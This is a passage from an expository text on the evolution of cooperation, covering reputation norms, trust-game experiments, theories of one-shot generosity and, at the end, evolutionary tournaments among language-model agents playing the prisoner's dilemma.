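The leading eight norms differ in how people should judge someone who helps a person in bad standing, and someone in bad standing who refuses to help another person in bad standing. Under one of the eight, *stern judging*, anyone who helps a person in bad standing is judged bad. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) has since characterised all the evolutionarily stable norms, including the leading eight, for populations in which everyone shares the same opinion of each member.

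### When people disagree about who is good

The assumption that everyone has the same opinion of each person is a strong one. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* equates it with having a central authority that announces everyone's standing. Hobbes's people have no such authority, and if they had one, they might also ask it to enforce their covenants.

When people judge for themselves, one misjudgement can lead to many. Suppose Ann wrongly thinks Bob is in bad standing and refuses to help him. Everyone who thinks well of Bob now thinks badly of Ann. Under stern judging, Ann also thinks badly of anybody who helps Bob.

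Suppose everybody watches every exchange and applies stern judging, but each observer gets 1 percent of judgements wrong. Two observers who see the same act agree about the donor only if they agree about the recipient, unless one of them makes an error. Nothing corrects these errors, so they accumulate, and the chance that two people agree moves halfway towards 50 percent every 17 rounds. Eventually, judgements of who is good are no better than coin tosses. A discriminator then gives and receives help half the time and earns 1 per round, while a defector receives help equally often but gives none, and earns 1.5.

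Simulations suggest that the problem isn't limited to stern judging. In 2018 Christian Hilbe, Laura Schmid and colleagues studied populations whose members saw only some interactions and made errors. The leading eight did not produce lasting cooperation, and in most cases did not evolve. *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017) likewise reports that cooperation became unstable when opinions were private, and that some norms that worked with public opinions no longer did. In its simulations, discriminators could coexist stably with people who helped everyone.

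The leading eight recover from a single disagreement at different speeds, according to *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*. In that model, people hold graded opinions instead of judging others as either good or bad, and missing information mainly affects how quickly opinions settle.

Gossip is an obvious remedy, and *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) belongs to a line of work on bringing opinions back together. In the stern-judging example, honest people do better than a rare defector if two observers agree more than 60 percent of the time. If any two people have a 10 percent chance of settling on a common opinion after each exchange, agreement stays at about 87 percent. Even a 1 percent chance would be just enough to keep it above 60 percent. But this assumes that people gossip honestly. An opportunist who can persuade others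 that he was refusing a cheat benefits from the standing rule without deserving to.

### What does a record need to contain?

A written record doesn't depend on what people think of each other. Heller and Mohlin consider a stranger who learns how her partner acted in a few randomly chosen earlier meetings. They call the dilemma *offensive* if defecting gains a player more against a cooperator than against a defector, and *defensive* if it gains more against a defector. Whether the stranger's information is enough for cooperation depends on which kind of dilemma the players face.

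For such a record to work, people must cooperate with partners who have cooperated and defect against partners who have defected. But a defection looks equally bad on a player's record whoever his partner was. He will defect only against likely defectors if he gains more by defecting against them than against cooperators, as he does in a defensive dilemma. In an offensive dilemma, he gains more by defecting against cooperators, so he is more tempted to defect against the people he is supposed to reward. Heller and Mohlin found that cooperation can last in defensive dilemmas if people see at least two of a partner's past acts, but that everybody eventually defects in offensive ones.

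In the cooperative outcome, everyone cooperates with a partner who has no visible defections and defects against one with two or more. Only some people defect after seeing a single defection. In one example, in which people see two acts, one in six do. The share has to stay below half because each defection turns up in about two later samples. If more than half of the people who saw it defected in response, defections would multiply as they do under a contagion strategy.

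The donation game lies on the borderline, since defecting gains a player 1 whatever the partner does. Heller and Mohlin show that cooperation can then be an equilibrium but is not evolutionarily stable. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, reach a similar result for complete records of a player's own acts. In the donation game, the only equilibrium in which every player strictly prefers his own action is the one where everyone defects. This result generalizes the weakness of image scoring, which a longer record does not remove. Even for defensive dilemmas, Clark and colleagues find that own-act records can support full cooperation only if the difference between the two gains is large enough, or the gain from exploiting a cooperator is small enough.

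Records that show more can support cooperation in more dilemmas. Heller and Mohlin compare three kinds:

| What people see of a partner's past | Where cooperation can last | Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of his acts | Defensive dilemmas | Not evolutionarily stable |
| His acts and what was done to him, in at least two meetings | Where the cheat gains less than half of what his victim loses | Yes: he gains 1 and the victim loses 3 |
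| Only his acts towards people who cooperated | All prisoner's dilemmas | Yes |

The last kind works because it leaves out justified refusals altogether, so nobody has to interpret them.

Clark and colleagues are more optimistic about the second kind. They show that complete records of both sides' acts can sustain cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, if people live long enough and errors are rare enough. A player keeps his good standing as long as each of his meetings ends in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. When he meets someone in bad standing, both defect, and later partners can see that he wasn't trying to exploit anyone without looking up the other person's history. But a player who cooperates with a defector also loses his good standing.

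How much cooperation reputation can support depends on how rare errors are. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, study people who see only whether a partner's past dealings succeeded or failed. A dealing always fails if either side defects, but it may also fail when both cooperate. With gains from defection like those in the donation game, cooperation is impossible unless dealings in which both sides cooperate succeed more than about 89 percent of the time. Just above that rate, people can achieve at most 56 percent of the payoff from full cooperation, and at a 95 percent success rate they can achieve at most 88 percent.

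Fudenberg and Wolitzky also show that errors hurt a community more than a fixed partnership, because distrust spreads to people who had no part in the original failure. They conclude that reputation in a large community is best suited to small stakes, such as advice or job recommendations. Hobbes's first performer faces much higher stakes, since he may be risking his life.

Much of this difficulty comes from games in which withholding help and cheating are the same act. Clark and colleagues show that if people can also walk away from a deal, records of each person's own acts are enough, because people can avoid a cheat without appearing to cheat. Hobbes's covenant has this feature, since a first mover who declines to trust someone has broken no promise. The record therefore only has to show whether second movers returned the favour when trusted. Honesty then does better than cheating if first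 movers know this more than a third of the time, as in Schliffke's model of known partners.

### Newcomers and new names

A newcomer has no record, and if everybody waits for him to prove himself to somebody else first, he can never start. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2005), in *The Evolution of Trust and Reputation*, simulated this problem in an online market with 256 buyers and 256 sellers. Both sides gained from an honest deal, but the seller gained more by keeping the buyer's money.

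Cautious buyers, who refused any seller without a sufficiently good rating, depended on buyers who trusted everybody to give honest sellers their first rating. When cautious buyers made up 8 percent of buyers at the start, the market survived. On average, sellers honoured a buyer's trust in 60 percent of meetings and abused it in 15 percent, and buyers refused to deal in the rest. When cautious buyers started below 7 percent, the trusting buyers died out too soon, and trade stopped.

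Diekmann and Przepiorka then had the cautious buyers trust any seller in their first deal. These buyers succeeded from a starting share of only 6 percent, and dishonest sellers disappeared. Someone in a population with records still has to take the first risk, as the brave reciprocator did in repeated games, but many people can benefit from the evidence this produces.

Sellers can also exploit a reputation once they have it. In Diekmann and Przepiorka's tournament, the winning seller honoured three deals and cheated in two, then honoured four and cheated in three, and so on. The winning buyer dealt with any seller who had honoured at least a third of his deals, so he trusted this one every time. When buyers judge sellers only by their average record, opportunists learn how often they can cheat and still be trusted.

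Records are even less effective if a cheat can discard his own. Suppose everyone trusts newcomers and anyone can change his name without penalty. A cheat can then earn 30, as much as one who kept leaving his partners, while an honest person earns 20. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) found in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* that if players can erase records of their own past acts, no cooperation is possible in equilibria where everyone strictly prefers what he is doing to any alternative.

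To deter people from changing names, a new name must be worth at least 1.1 less than an established one. The same gap was needed between new and established relationships when partners could leave. If people refuse newcomers' first deals at random but trust them afterwards, they can accept at most 44 percent of those first deals. This penalty falls on honest newcomers too, as did the waiting period for new partners. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed it for online markets in 2001.

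A fee of 1.1 for each name would have the same effect, and somebody else could use the money, whereas nobody benefits from a refused deal. If people can't change their names, the reason for distrust disappears. A newcomer with only one name would earn 3 by cheating and 20 by staying honest, provided that enough people hear what he did. A village may therefore have less reason to distrust a stranger who brings a letter from his home village than one who could be from anywhere.

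### Punishing people with a bad name

In the cases discussed so far, people punish cheats only by refusing to help them. People could also harm cheats at some loss to themselves, but they would need to know who had cheated, and others would need to distinguish punishment from aggression. Those who help but leave the punishing to others would also avoid this loss and so do better than the punishers.

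*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) combines punishment with reputation in a game where helping gives the recipient b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the helper. Reciprocators help anyone if somebody helped them in the previous round. Otherwise, they help people in good standing and punish those in bad standing, which lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5 and the target's by 1.5. Only people who follow this whole rule are in good standing, so someone who helps everybody but never punishes is in bad standing as long as there are defectors to punish.

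Without punishment, the population settles at half reciprocators and half defectors, with an average payoff of 0.75. Defectors survive because reciprocators who have just received help pass it on to anyone. With punishment, reciprocators rise to about 70 percent and the average payoff to 1.13, so the gain from cooperation exceeds the payoff lost to punishing. But punishment makes it harder for cooperation to start. A few reciprocators can spread among defectors without it, but with it they need to be about 18 percent of the population, because a rare punisher lowers his own payoff by punishing nearly everyone he meets.

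The remaining defectors protect the reciprocators from unconditional cooperators, who could drift into a tit-for-tat population. Here an unconditional cooperator is treated like a defector but also gives up payoff to help others, so he always earns 1 less than a defector. Defectors and reciprocators earn the same in the stable mixture, so he does worse than both.

Sasaki and Uchida compare this with ordinary *strong reciprocity*, in which people help the good and punish the bad but don't pass help on. If strong reciprocators start at more than 12.5 percent of the population, they can eliminate defectors. With nobody left to punish, unconditional cooperators can then drift in. If keeping track of reputations reduces strong reciprocators' payoffs even slightly, they earn less than unconditional cooperators, and defectors eventually take over. The mixed population can withstand such a reduction.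 If it is 0.1 per round, reciprocators still make up about 64 percent.

The population is stable, but almost a third of it never helps anyone, and the average payoff is little more than half of the 2 that full cooperation would bring. The model assumes that everyone knows everyone's standing and nobody makes a mistake. To judge a person correctly, observers must know whether he received help in the previous round, whether his present partner is in good standing, and whether he helped or punished that partner. If they disagree about the partner's standing, some will see a punisher as an aggressor and punish him in turn.

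## Do real people cooperate with strangers for these reasons?

Laboratory experiments can measure separately how readily people start cooperating and how much they give back. The best-known is the investment game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995). They gave 32 first movers $10 each, and each could send any part of it to an anonymous stranger in another room. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the stranger chose how much to send back.

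Purely selfish players would send and return nothing, but 30 of the 32 first movers sent something, and the average amount sent was $5.16. Second movers returned $4.66 on average, about 30 percent of what they received, and only a minority of first movers got back more than they had sent.

Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin combined 162 versions of the game, with more than 23,000 participants, in *Trust Games: A Meta-Analysis* (2011). On average, first movers sent half their money and second movers returned 37 percent of what they received. Sending money was therefore slightly profitable on average, since a first mover breaks even if the second mover returns one third of what he received.

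People may send money because they like to give, not because they trust the recipient. James Cox tested for this in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (2004) by comparing the ordinary trust game with a version in which the recipient could return nothing. First movers sent about $6 out of $10 in the ordinary game and about $3.60 when nothing could be returned. Second movers returned about $4.90, but gave only about $2.10 when they had the same amounts of money without a first mover having chosen to send them any. So more than half of what first movers sent was generosity, and more than half of what second movers returned was a response to having been trusted.

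### Starting in order to take more later

A first mover may also start cooperating because he hopes to exploit his partner later. Ho and Weigelt (2004) studied this in *Trust among Strangers*, which has the same title as the paper by Bicchieri and colleagues. Two anonymous players, Red and Blue, take turns controlling a sum of money. Red begins with 4 and can either end the game and divide the money as she likes, or pass it to Blue, which doubles it. Blue then has the same choice with 8, and Red with 16. If Red passes again, Blue has 32 and can only decide how to divide it.

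When Red passes the first 4, she may be planning to take the 16 if it comes back to her. Ho and Weigelt call this *pseudo trust*. When she passes the 16, she gives up control for good. If she would otherwise have kept all 16, she gains only if Blue gives her more than half of the 32.

Players were less willing to pass in later stages, as one would expect if some of the early passing was pseudo trust. Most were untrustworthy and claimed the whole gain when they could, but they shared more when they could be certain that the other player had really trusted them. Raising the stakes tenfold made people more trusting and more trustworthy, so their generosity wasn't just indifference to small sums. Over time, first movers trusted more or less often depending on how well trusting had paid, much as evolutionary models assume.

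### When the same people meet again

Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette studied repeated prisoner's dilemmas in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). Participants played many games, each with a new partner, so they could learn from experience. In each round, a player earned 50 for exploiting a partner, 25 if both defected and 12 for being exploited. The experimenters varied the payoff for mutual cooperation and the probability w that a game would continue for another round.

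For each combination, one can calculate how common tit-for-tat players must be to do better than constant defectors:

| w | Payoff for mutual cooperation | Share of tit-for-tat needed | Cooperation among experienced players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | no share is enough | low |
| 0.5 | 40 | 72% | low |
| 0.5 | 48 | 38% | intermediate |
| 0.75 | 32 | 81% | low |
| 0.75 | 40 | 27% | high |
| 0.75 | 48 | 16% | highest |

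In five of the six cases, tit-for-tat would resist defectors if everyone played it. But cooperation became common only where tit-for-tat could succeed even if most other people defected. People who don't know what their partners will do seem to need a margin of safety before they cooperate first. In the donation game with w = 0.9, tit-for-tat does better than defection once just 5.6 percent of the population plays it, so these results suggest most experienced players would cooperate.

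In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), Dal Bó and Fréchette had participants specify complete strategies. Most chose constant defection, tit-for-tat, or a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects and then always defects. The last two are strategies of brave reciprocity in Sugden's sense.

Reciprocity is less exact when people have several partners. In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, participants met a random member of their group in each round and could sometimes exclude a partner. They cooperated in 57 percent of rounds and copied the partner's previous choice in 70 percent. If both players had independently cooperated 57 percent of the time, their choices would have matched only 51 percent of the time. Participants copied less in larger groups and cooperated less with partners they hadn't met for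 a while, perhaps because they had more to remember.

### Strangers in a small community

Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari tested cooperation without personal relationships in *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future* (2009). Groups of four people played a donation game with b = 20 and c = 5, changing partners at random. After each round, the game had a 95 percent chance of continuing. In the basic version, participants knew only what had happened to them and could not identify their partners. If everyone responded to a defection by defecting against everybody, the first defector would earn a total of about 39, compared with 300 from continued cooperation.

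Participants cooperated about 60 percent of the time in this version. Showing them what others had done, without names, hardly increased cooperation. When they could also see who had done it, cooperation rose to about 80 percent, and when they refused to cooperate, it was mostly with people who had defected. Cooperation also rose when participants could pay to reduce the earnings of a partner who had just cheated them. Theories of reputation predict the increase with names, but the 60 percent without names is harder to interpret because each player in a group of four meets the same three people repeatedly.

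In *Money and trust among strangers* (2013), Camera, Casari and Maria Bigoni compared groups of up to 32 people. Cooperation fell as groups grew, even though its benefits stayed the same. Cooperation remained stable when participants could give worthless tokens in return for help. The tokens served as money because participants came to help those who offered one, trusting that they could later exchange it for help from others.

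### Why help someone you will never meet again?

None of these forms of repetition explains why people are generous in a single anonymous meeting. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive* gives the example of people tipping in a foreign restaurant they will never visit again. People also give away money in the dictator game, a laboratory experiment in which one person alone decides how to divide a sum with an anonymous stranger.

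One explanation is that human social psychology evolved in small groups of relatives and lasting partners, where help usually brought some return, and that the same feelings now lead people to help strangers who will never help them back. *Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) describes this as the *big mistake* hypothesis. Similarly, a taste for sugar and fat was useful when food was scarce but now leads people to overeat.

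Critics reply that hunter-gatherers did meet strangers, for example when trading or feuding, and that people can tell when a favour is likely to be returned. In *Investigating social-contextual determinants of cooperation in incarcerated violent offenders*, participants shared an average of 5.36 units when they were going to play another round with the same partner, 4.04 in a single meeting and 3.57 in a last round. Half the participants were not offenders, and both groups showed this pattern. Participants distinguished a single meeting from the start of a longer interaction, but they still shared a good deal in a single meeting.

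### Uncertainty about whether a meeting is the last

*Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) offers an explanation that fits both facts. In this account, our ancestors did meet strangers but could never be sure whether they would see them again. Mistaking a single meeting for the start of a relationship wastes one favour, while the opposite mistake can lose a whole series of exchanges.

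In the donation game with a tit-for-tat partner, and w = 0.9 for relationships that continue, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3 if the players meet only once. If the relationship continues, cooperating earns 20 and defecting still earns 3. Cooperating therefore loses 1 in the first case and gains 17 in the second, so it earns more on average if the chance of a continuing relationship is above 1/18, or 5.6 percent. If the partner may defect instead, the chance of a continuing relationship multiplied by the chance that he reciprocates must exceed 1/18.

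Delton and colleagues simulated 500 agents over 10,000 generations. In each generation, agents formed random pairs and played either one round or a repeated game. Each agent saw a cue that was usually, but not always, higher in repeated games, and used it to judge which type was more likely. It then either cooperated by playing tit-for-tat or defected throughout. Agents inherited one probability of cooperating when they judged the game to be repeated and another when they judged it to be one-shot. At the start, they nearly always cooperated in games they judged to be repeated and almost never in games they judged to be one-shot.

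With b = 3, c = 1 and half of all games one-shot, an agent who concluded that a game was one-shot was wrong 16 percent of the time. Agents evolved to cooperate in 96 percent of the games they believed to be one-shot if repeated games averaged ten rounds, and in 87 percent if they averaged five. When clearer cues reduced the chance of being wrong to 7 percent, agents still cooperated 47 percent of the time if repeated games averaged ten rounds. Selection for cooperating was then very weak, because 7 percent is only just above the threshold of 5.6 percent.

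In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the strength of evidence they needed could evolve. They came to treat most meetings as the start of a relationship. They cooperated in about 60 percent of one-shot games and defected in only 1 percent of repeated ones. Cooperation also evolved when 5 percent of intended favours failed and agents never forgave a defection.

Generosity of this kind doesn't require a biased mind, because an agent who thinks a relationship has a 16 percent chance of continuing can calculate that cooperating is worthwhile. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, likewise found that selection in this model produces the behaviour of an unbiased, rational agent.

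### What if a player can defect first and apologise?

The figure of 17 assumes that an agent who defects at the first meeting never stops defecting. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, replaced constant defection with a strategy that defects once and then cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, this player earns 18.3 in a lasting relationship, the same as Sugden's cautious player. Treating a lasting partner as a passing stranger now lowers his payoff by 1.7 instead of 17. Cooperating first then gives the higher expected payoff only if the relationship has more than a 37 percent chance of continuing.

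Zefferman also ran simulations with the more forgiving tit-for-two-tats and a savvier player who defects once, cooperates next and then permanently stops cooperating if his partner defects. Against a forgiving partner, this player gets 21 in a lasting relationship, while someone who cooperates from the start gets 20. He therefore does better by defecting first, even if he is certain that they will meet again. In these simulations, cooperation at first meetings nearly vanished for every combination of benefits, relationship lengths and cues that Delton and colleagues had tried.

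But two of these savvier players still cooperate from the second round on and earn 18 each. Reciprocity survives in Zefferman's population without the disposition to start it at the first meeting.

In *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied that this result agrees with their model. If defecting is the best opening move even in a relationship that is sure to last, uncertainty gives nobody a reason to cooperate with a stranger. They had assumed that reciprocity already existed and asked only what uncertainty would add.

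The reply is fair, but it reduces what the model explains. If people already open lasting relationships by cooperating, uncertainty gives them a reason to treat strangers the same way, but the model doesn't explain why lasting relationships should open with cooperation. Zimmermann and Efferson also object that the model's agents can't change their behaviour when they learn more about how long a relationship will last. When Zimmermann and Efferson allowed this, generosity at first meetings no longer evolved reliably.

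### Cultural group selection

Zefferman argues that the variety of possible outcomes supports a different account. People who deal with each other repeatedly can settle into many patterns, some more cooperative than others, and a newcomer usually does best by following the local one. Selection should therefore favour people who readily learn their group's norms. If groups then compete, those with more cooperative norms tend to win and their norms spread, a process called *cultural group selection*.

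Competition between groups can favour starting cooperation as well as returning it. In the example above, members of a group where everyone cooperates at the first meeting earn 20 from each lasting relationship, compared with 18 in a group where everyone waits a round. They also earn 2 instead of 0 from a partner they never meet again. These advantages could help the group displace its neighbours, even though a member of either group would lose by changing only his own opening move.

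Under cultural group selection, unlike the big mistake hypothesis, cooperation in one-shot meetings could have been useful in the past, at least between members of the same group. Raihani and Bshary point out that this makes the laboratory results puzzling in another way, because many participants help an anonymous stranger even though they have no obvious reason to think he belongs to their group. They also report doubts about whether people copy norms that lower their own payoff, since people seem to consider whether copying is worthwhile.

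Competition between groups affects people's behaviour today. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports an experiment in which it greatly increased contributions to a common fund, even though the groups changed after every round. But the competition gave participants a direct reason to contribute, so their response doesn't show whether ancient competition made people more generous.

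### Ambiguous reciprocity

*Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) compared repeated meetings, group competition and the two together. In its game, each player has 1 unit. The first mover transfers any part of it, and the second then does the same. Each transfer doubles before the other player receives it. An agent inherits an opening transfer and a rule for replying to each possible transfer, so the two can evolve separately.

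The replies fall into several types:

- *Perfect reciprocity* returns exactly what the partner gave.
- *Escalating reciprocity* gives more than the partner did when possible, so two escalators end up giving everything.
- *De-escalating reciprocity* gives less, so two de-escalators end up giving nothing.
- *Ambiguous reciprocity* answers low transfers with more and high transfers with less, so two ambiguous players settle somewhere in between.

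Ambiguous reciprocity can undermine a cooperative population, even though it looks harmless. Suppose transfers double in value on the way to the recipient, and everyone is an escalator who answers a transfer of t with 0.6 + 0.4t. They all end up transferring 1 and gain 1 per exchange. Now a newcomer answers with 0.6 + 0.3t, so he gives 0.9 in return for a full transfer. In a long relationship between the two, the newcomer settles at transferring 0.89 and the escalator at 0.95. The newcomer then gains 1.02 per exchange and the escalator 0.82. Two newcomers paired with each other gain 0.86 each. Newcomers do better than escalators against both types, so they take over, although everyone ends up with less than before.

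This happens because the escalators hardly react when someone gives less. If they had answered with 0.2 + 0.8t, a similar newcomer who answered with 0.2 + 0.7t would have gained only 0.86 from them and died out. In general, to keep out newcomers who give less, escalators must reduce their reply by more than half a unit for each unit a partner holds back. The threshold of one half is c/b again, because each unit is worth 2 to the person who receives it.

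While everyone gives the maximum, nobody has to respond to a smaller transfer, so selection does not keep those responses strict. They drift until ambiguous players can invade. In the simulations, de-escalators then replaced the ambiguous players and cooperation collapsed. Tit-for-tat populations have the same weakness when unconditional cooperators drift in, but here small differences in how much people give are enough to cause the collapse.

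Repeated meetings often sustained cooperation when Efferson and colleagues excluded ambiguous replies. Cooperation sometimes appeared when they allowed such replies, but it never lasted. Extending relationships from 100 to 1,000 exchanges made almost no difference, and cooperation stayed very low even when transfers quadrupled. The researchers conclude that repeated meetings in the past can't explain one-shot generosity if repetition can't even explain cooperation in repeated meetings.

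### Repeated meetings and group competition together

Group competition alone also did badly in these simulations, which had 40 groups of 24 agents. It produced cooperation within groups only if three conditions held together. No more than about a third of each group's members could move away in each generation. They had to move before exchanging help, so that the gains stayed in the group that produced them. Even small differences in wealth had to strongly affect which group won. Cooperative groups also lost much of their advantage if they kept competing with groups descended from them.

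Combining repeated meetings with competition between groups often produced far more cooperation than the sum of what each produced alone. Repeated meetings allowed cooperation to be stable within a group, and competition removed groups in which ambiguous players had begun to undermine it. Groups didn't need to differ greatly, since only about 4 to 7 percent of the variation in strategies was between groups.

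Agents in these combined simulations typically opened with generous transfers to members of their own group and escalated, but opened with low transfers to outsiders and de-escalated. Efferson and colleagues looked for the same pattern among the Ngenika and Perepka, two farming peoples who live about 30 kilometres apart in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. Nobody in either group remembered any hostilities between them.

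Participants played the game once, for money, with an anonymous partner from their own or the other group. Each player had five kina, about half a high daily wage for a local labourer. Second movers said in advance how much they would return for each amount they might receive, so the experimenters could measure how they reciprocated without relying on what their partners happened to give.

First movers had about six times the odds of making a higher transfer when the recipient was from their own group. Second movers returned more to first movers who gave more, regardless of group, but they escalated with their own group and de-escalated with the other. Of the three simulated models, only the combined one regularly produced this pattern.

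### What can an experiment reveal about evolution?

The Papua New Guinea results count against explanations that predict people will treat insiders and outsiders the same. They don't establish that ancient group competition produced the difference, because people who learned as children to be generous to their own group and careful with others could behave the same way. Efferson and colleagues say that much about ancestral life, such as how often people moved between groups, will probably remain unknown.

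Several other histories could have led to one-shot generosity. Raihani and Bshary suggest that people may help strangers to find out who would make a good long-term partner. People may also be used to helping in small instalments and stopping if the other person gives nothing back. A standard one-shot experiment allows neither, so it can show that people still help, but not which situation first made helping worthwhile.

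It is also hard to know what participants believe about the game. Delton and colleagues point out that generosity falls when the procedure makes anonymity obvious, and rises when people see a picture of eyes, even though the picture can't affect their payoffs. In their view, someone may sincerely say that a meeting is anonymous while the part of the mind that governs cooperation responds as if others were watching. Zimmermann and Efferson see the effect of the eyes as a problem for the uncertainty model, because an unbiased agent would ignore an irrelevant picture.

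Cultural group selection predicts that groups will differ in their norms, so comparing societies can help test it. But Raihani and Bshary cite research in which communities within one culture differed about as much as whole cultures had in earlier studies. Many of those earlier studies sampled only one or a few communities per culture, so some of the differences attributed to culture may have come from local conditions.

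## Which dispositions win when AI agents compete?

Researchers can put AI agents through selection and record every generation to see which dispositions it favours, but they cannot rerun human evolution to do the same. The agents in these experiments are mostly *large language models*, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and respond to *prompts*, which are instructions written in ordinary language.

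### How operators select among agents

The people who run AI agents decide which ones become more common. A user may copy the prompt of a friend whose assistant gets better deals, or switch to the friend's model. A company may retrain a model on the behaviour of its most profitable agents, or withdraw a version that loses customers. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) argues that deployed agents meet the conditions for evolution because they differ in model and prompt, later agents inherit features from earlier ones, and users and developers favour those that perform better.

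The agents don't need to know that any of this is happening. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to 20 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a profitable agent's.

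Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the first market and fell from 37 to 10 percent in the second. Agents in the second market that wrote less were cheaper to run, but they also did less of the work that leads to a correct answer, so accuracy fell even though no agent gained by being wrong.

The experiment didn't involve cooperation, but the same thing could happen to cooperation. Operators may select agents for profit or speed, and if whatever makes an agent fast also makes it less likely to return a favour, both traits will spread.

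### Strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (January 2025) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three kinds of prompt. The first described the game directly, the second also asked the model to criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the third replaced the game with a story, such as a trade negotiation. ChatGPT-4o then turned all the strategies into computer code.

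The strategies then competed in populations of 12. Each player had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy of that kind for each match. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds and used the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, where mutual cooperation earns each player 3 per round and mutual defection earns 1. After everyone had played everyone else, a copy of one player replaced a randomly chosen player. Players with higher total payoffs were more likely to be copied. This *Moran process* continued until all 12 players had the same attitude.

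With the direct prompt, the results were as follows:

- **Cooperating first:** Cooperative and neutral strategies usually cooperated in the first round, while aggressive ones usually defected.
- **Returning cooperation:** Cooperative and neutral strategies broadly followed tit-for-tat and cooperated with each other in at least 98 percent of rounds.
- **Surviving opportunists:** When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, aggression took over in 14 percent of runs for ChatGPT-4o and 4 percent for Claude. If attitude had made no difference, it would have done so in 33 percent.

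ChatGPT-4o's cooperators were more vulnerable than Claude's when most players were aggressive. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 1.81 per round from each other, while a cooperative one earned 1.55 from them. In a large population with just these two types, cooperators would have to make up about 22 percent of players to spread. Claude's cooperators would need about 9 percent, mainly because Claude wrote less effective aggressive strategies.

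Francisco León Zúñiga Bolívar has since repeated the test with newer models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (May 2026) covers four American models, and *Not a Monolith* (August 2026) covers models from four Chinese companies. The table gives the percentage of runs in which aggression took over with the direct prompt. "Noise" means that each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed, and "aggressive majority" means that 8 of the 12 players started out aggressive.

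| Model | Published | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Jan 2025 | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jan 2025 | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2026 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | May 2026 | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | May 2026 | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
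| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Aug 2026 | 9 | 42 | 37 | 75 |
| Qwen3-Max | Aug 2026 | 1 | 44 | 19 | 77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Aug 2026 | 2 | 28 | 17 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | Aug 2026 | 8 | 35 | 45 | 72 |
| *If attitude made no difference* | | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Without noise, aggressive strategies did worse than chance for nearly every model, even when they started in the majority. Noise removed much of this disadvantage. Two tit-for-tat players average only 2.25 per round under this much noise, because their mistakes set off retaliation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies averaged 2.07 with each other, while ChatGPT-4o's averaged 2.62.

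The three groups of models aren't strictly comparable because different models translated their strategies: ChatGPT-4o in the first study, each company's own model in the second, and GPT-5.4 Mini in the third. When Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model translate about a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies, aggression's share of the runs changed by at most 4 percentage points. Switching translators did reverse whether the cooperative or the neutral attitude won more often in 5 of 12 conditions, but this matters little because those two attitudes behave almost identically.

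### When a model chooses every move

In these studies, the models wrote a strategy but did not play the game themselves. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) instead had models choose each move, given the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after each round. The models competed with classical strategies such as tit-for-tat in populations of 24. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well became more common in the next phase.

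The chance of another round, w, was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. With Axelrod's payoffs, tit-for-tat resists constant defection only if w is above 1/2, so cooperation should have failed when w was 0.25, and it did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2 percent of its moves in those games and grew from 2 agents to 16. The other 8 survivors played suspicious tit-for-tat, which also defects on the first move. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini never defected first and had died out by the third phase.

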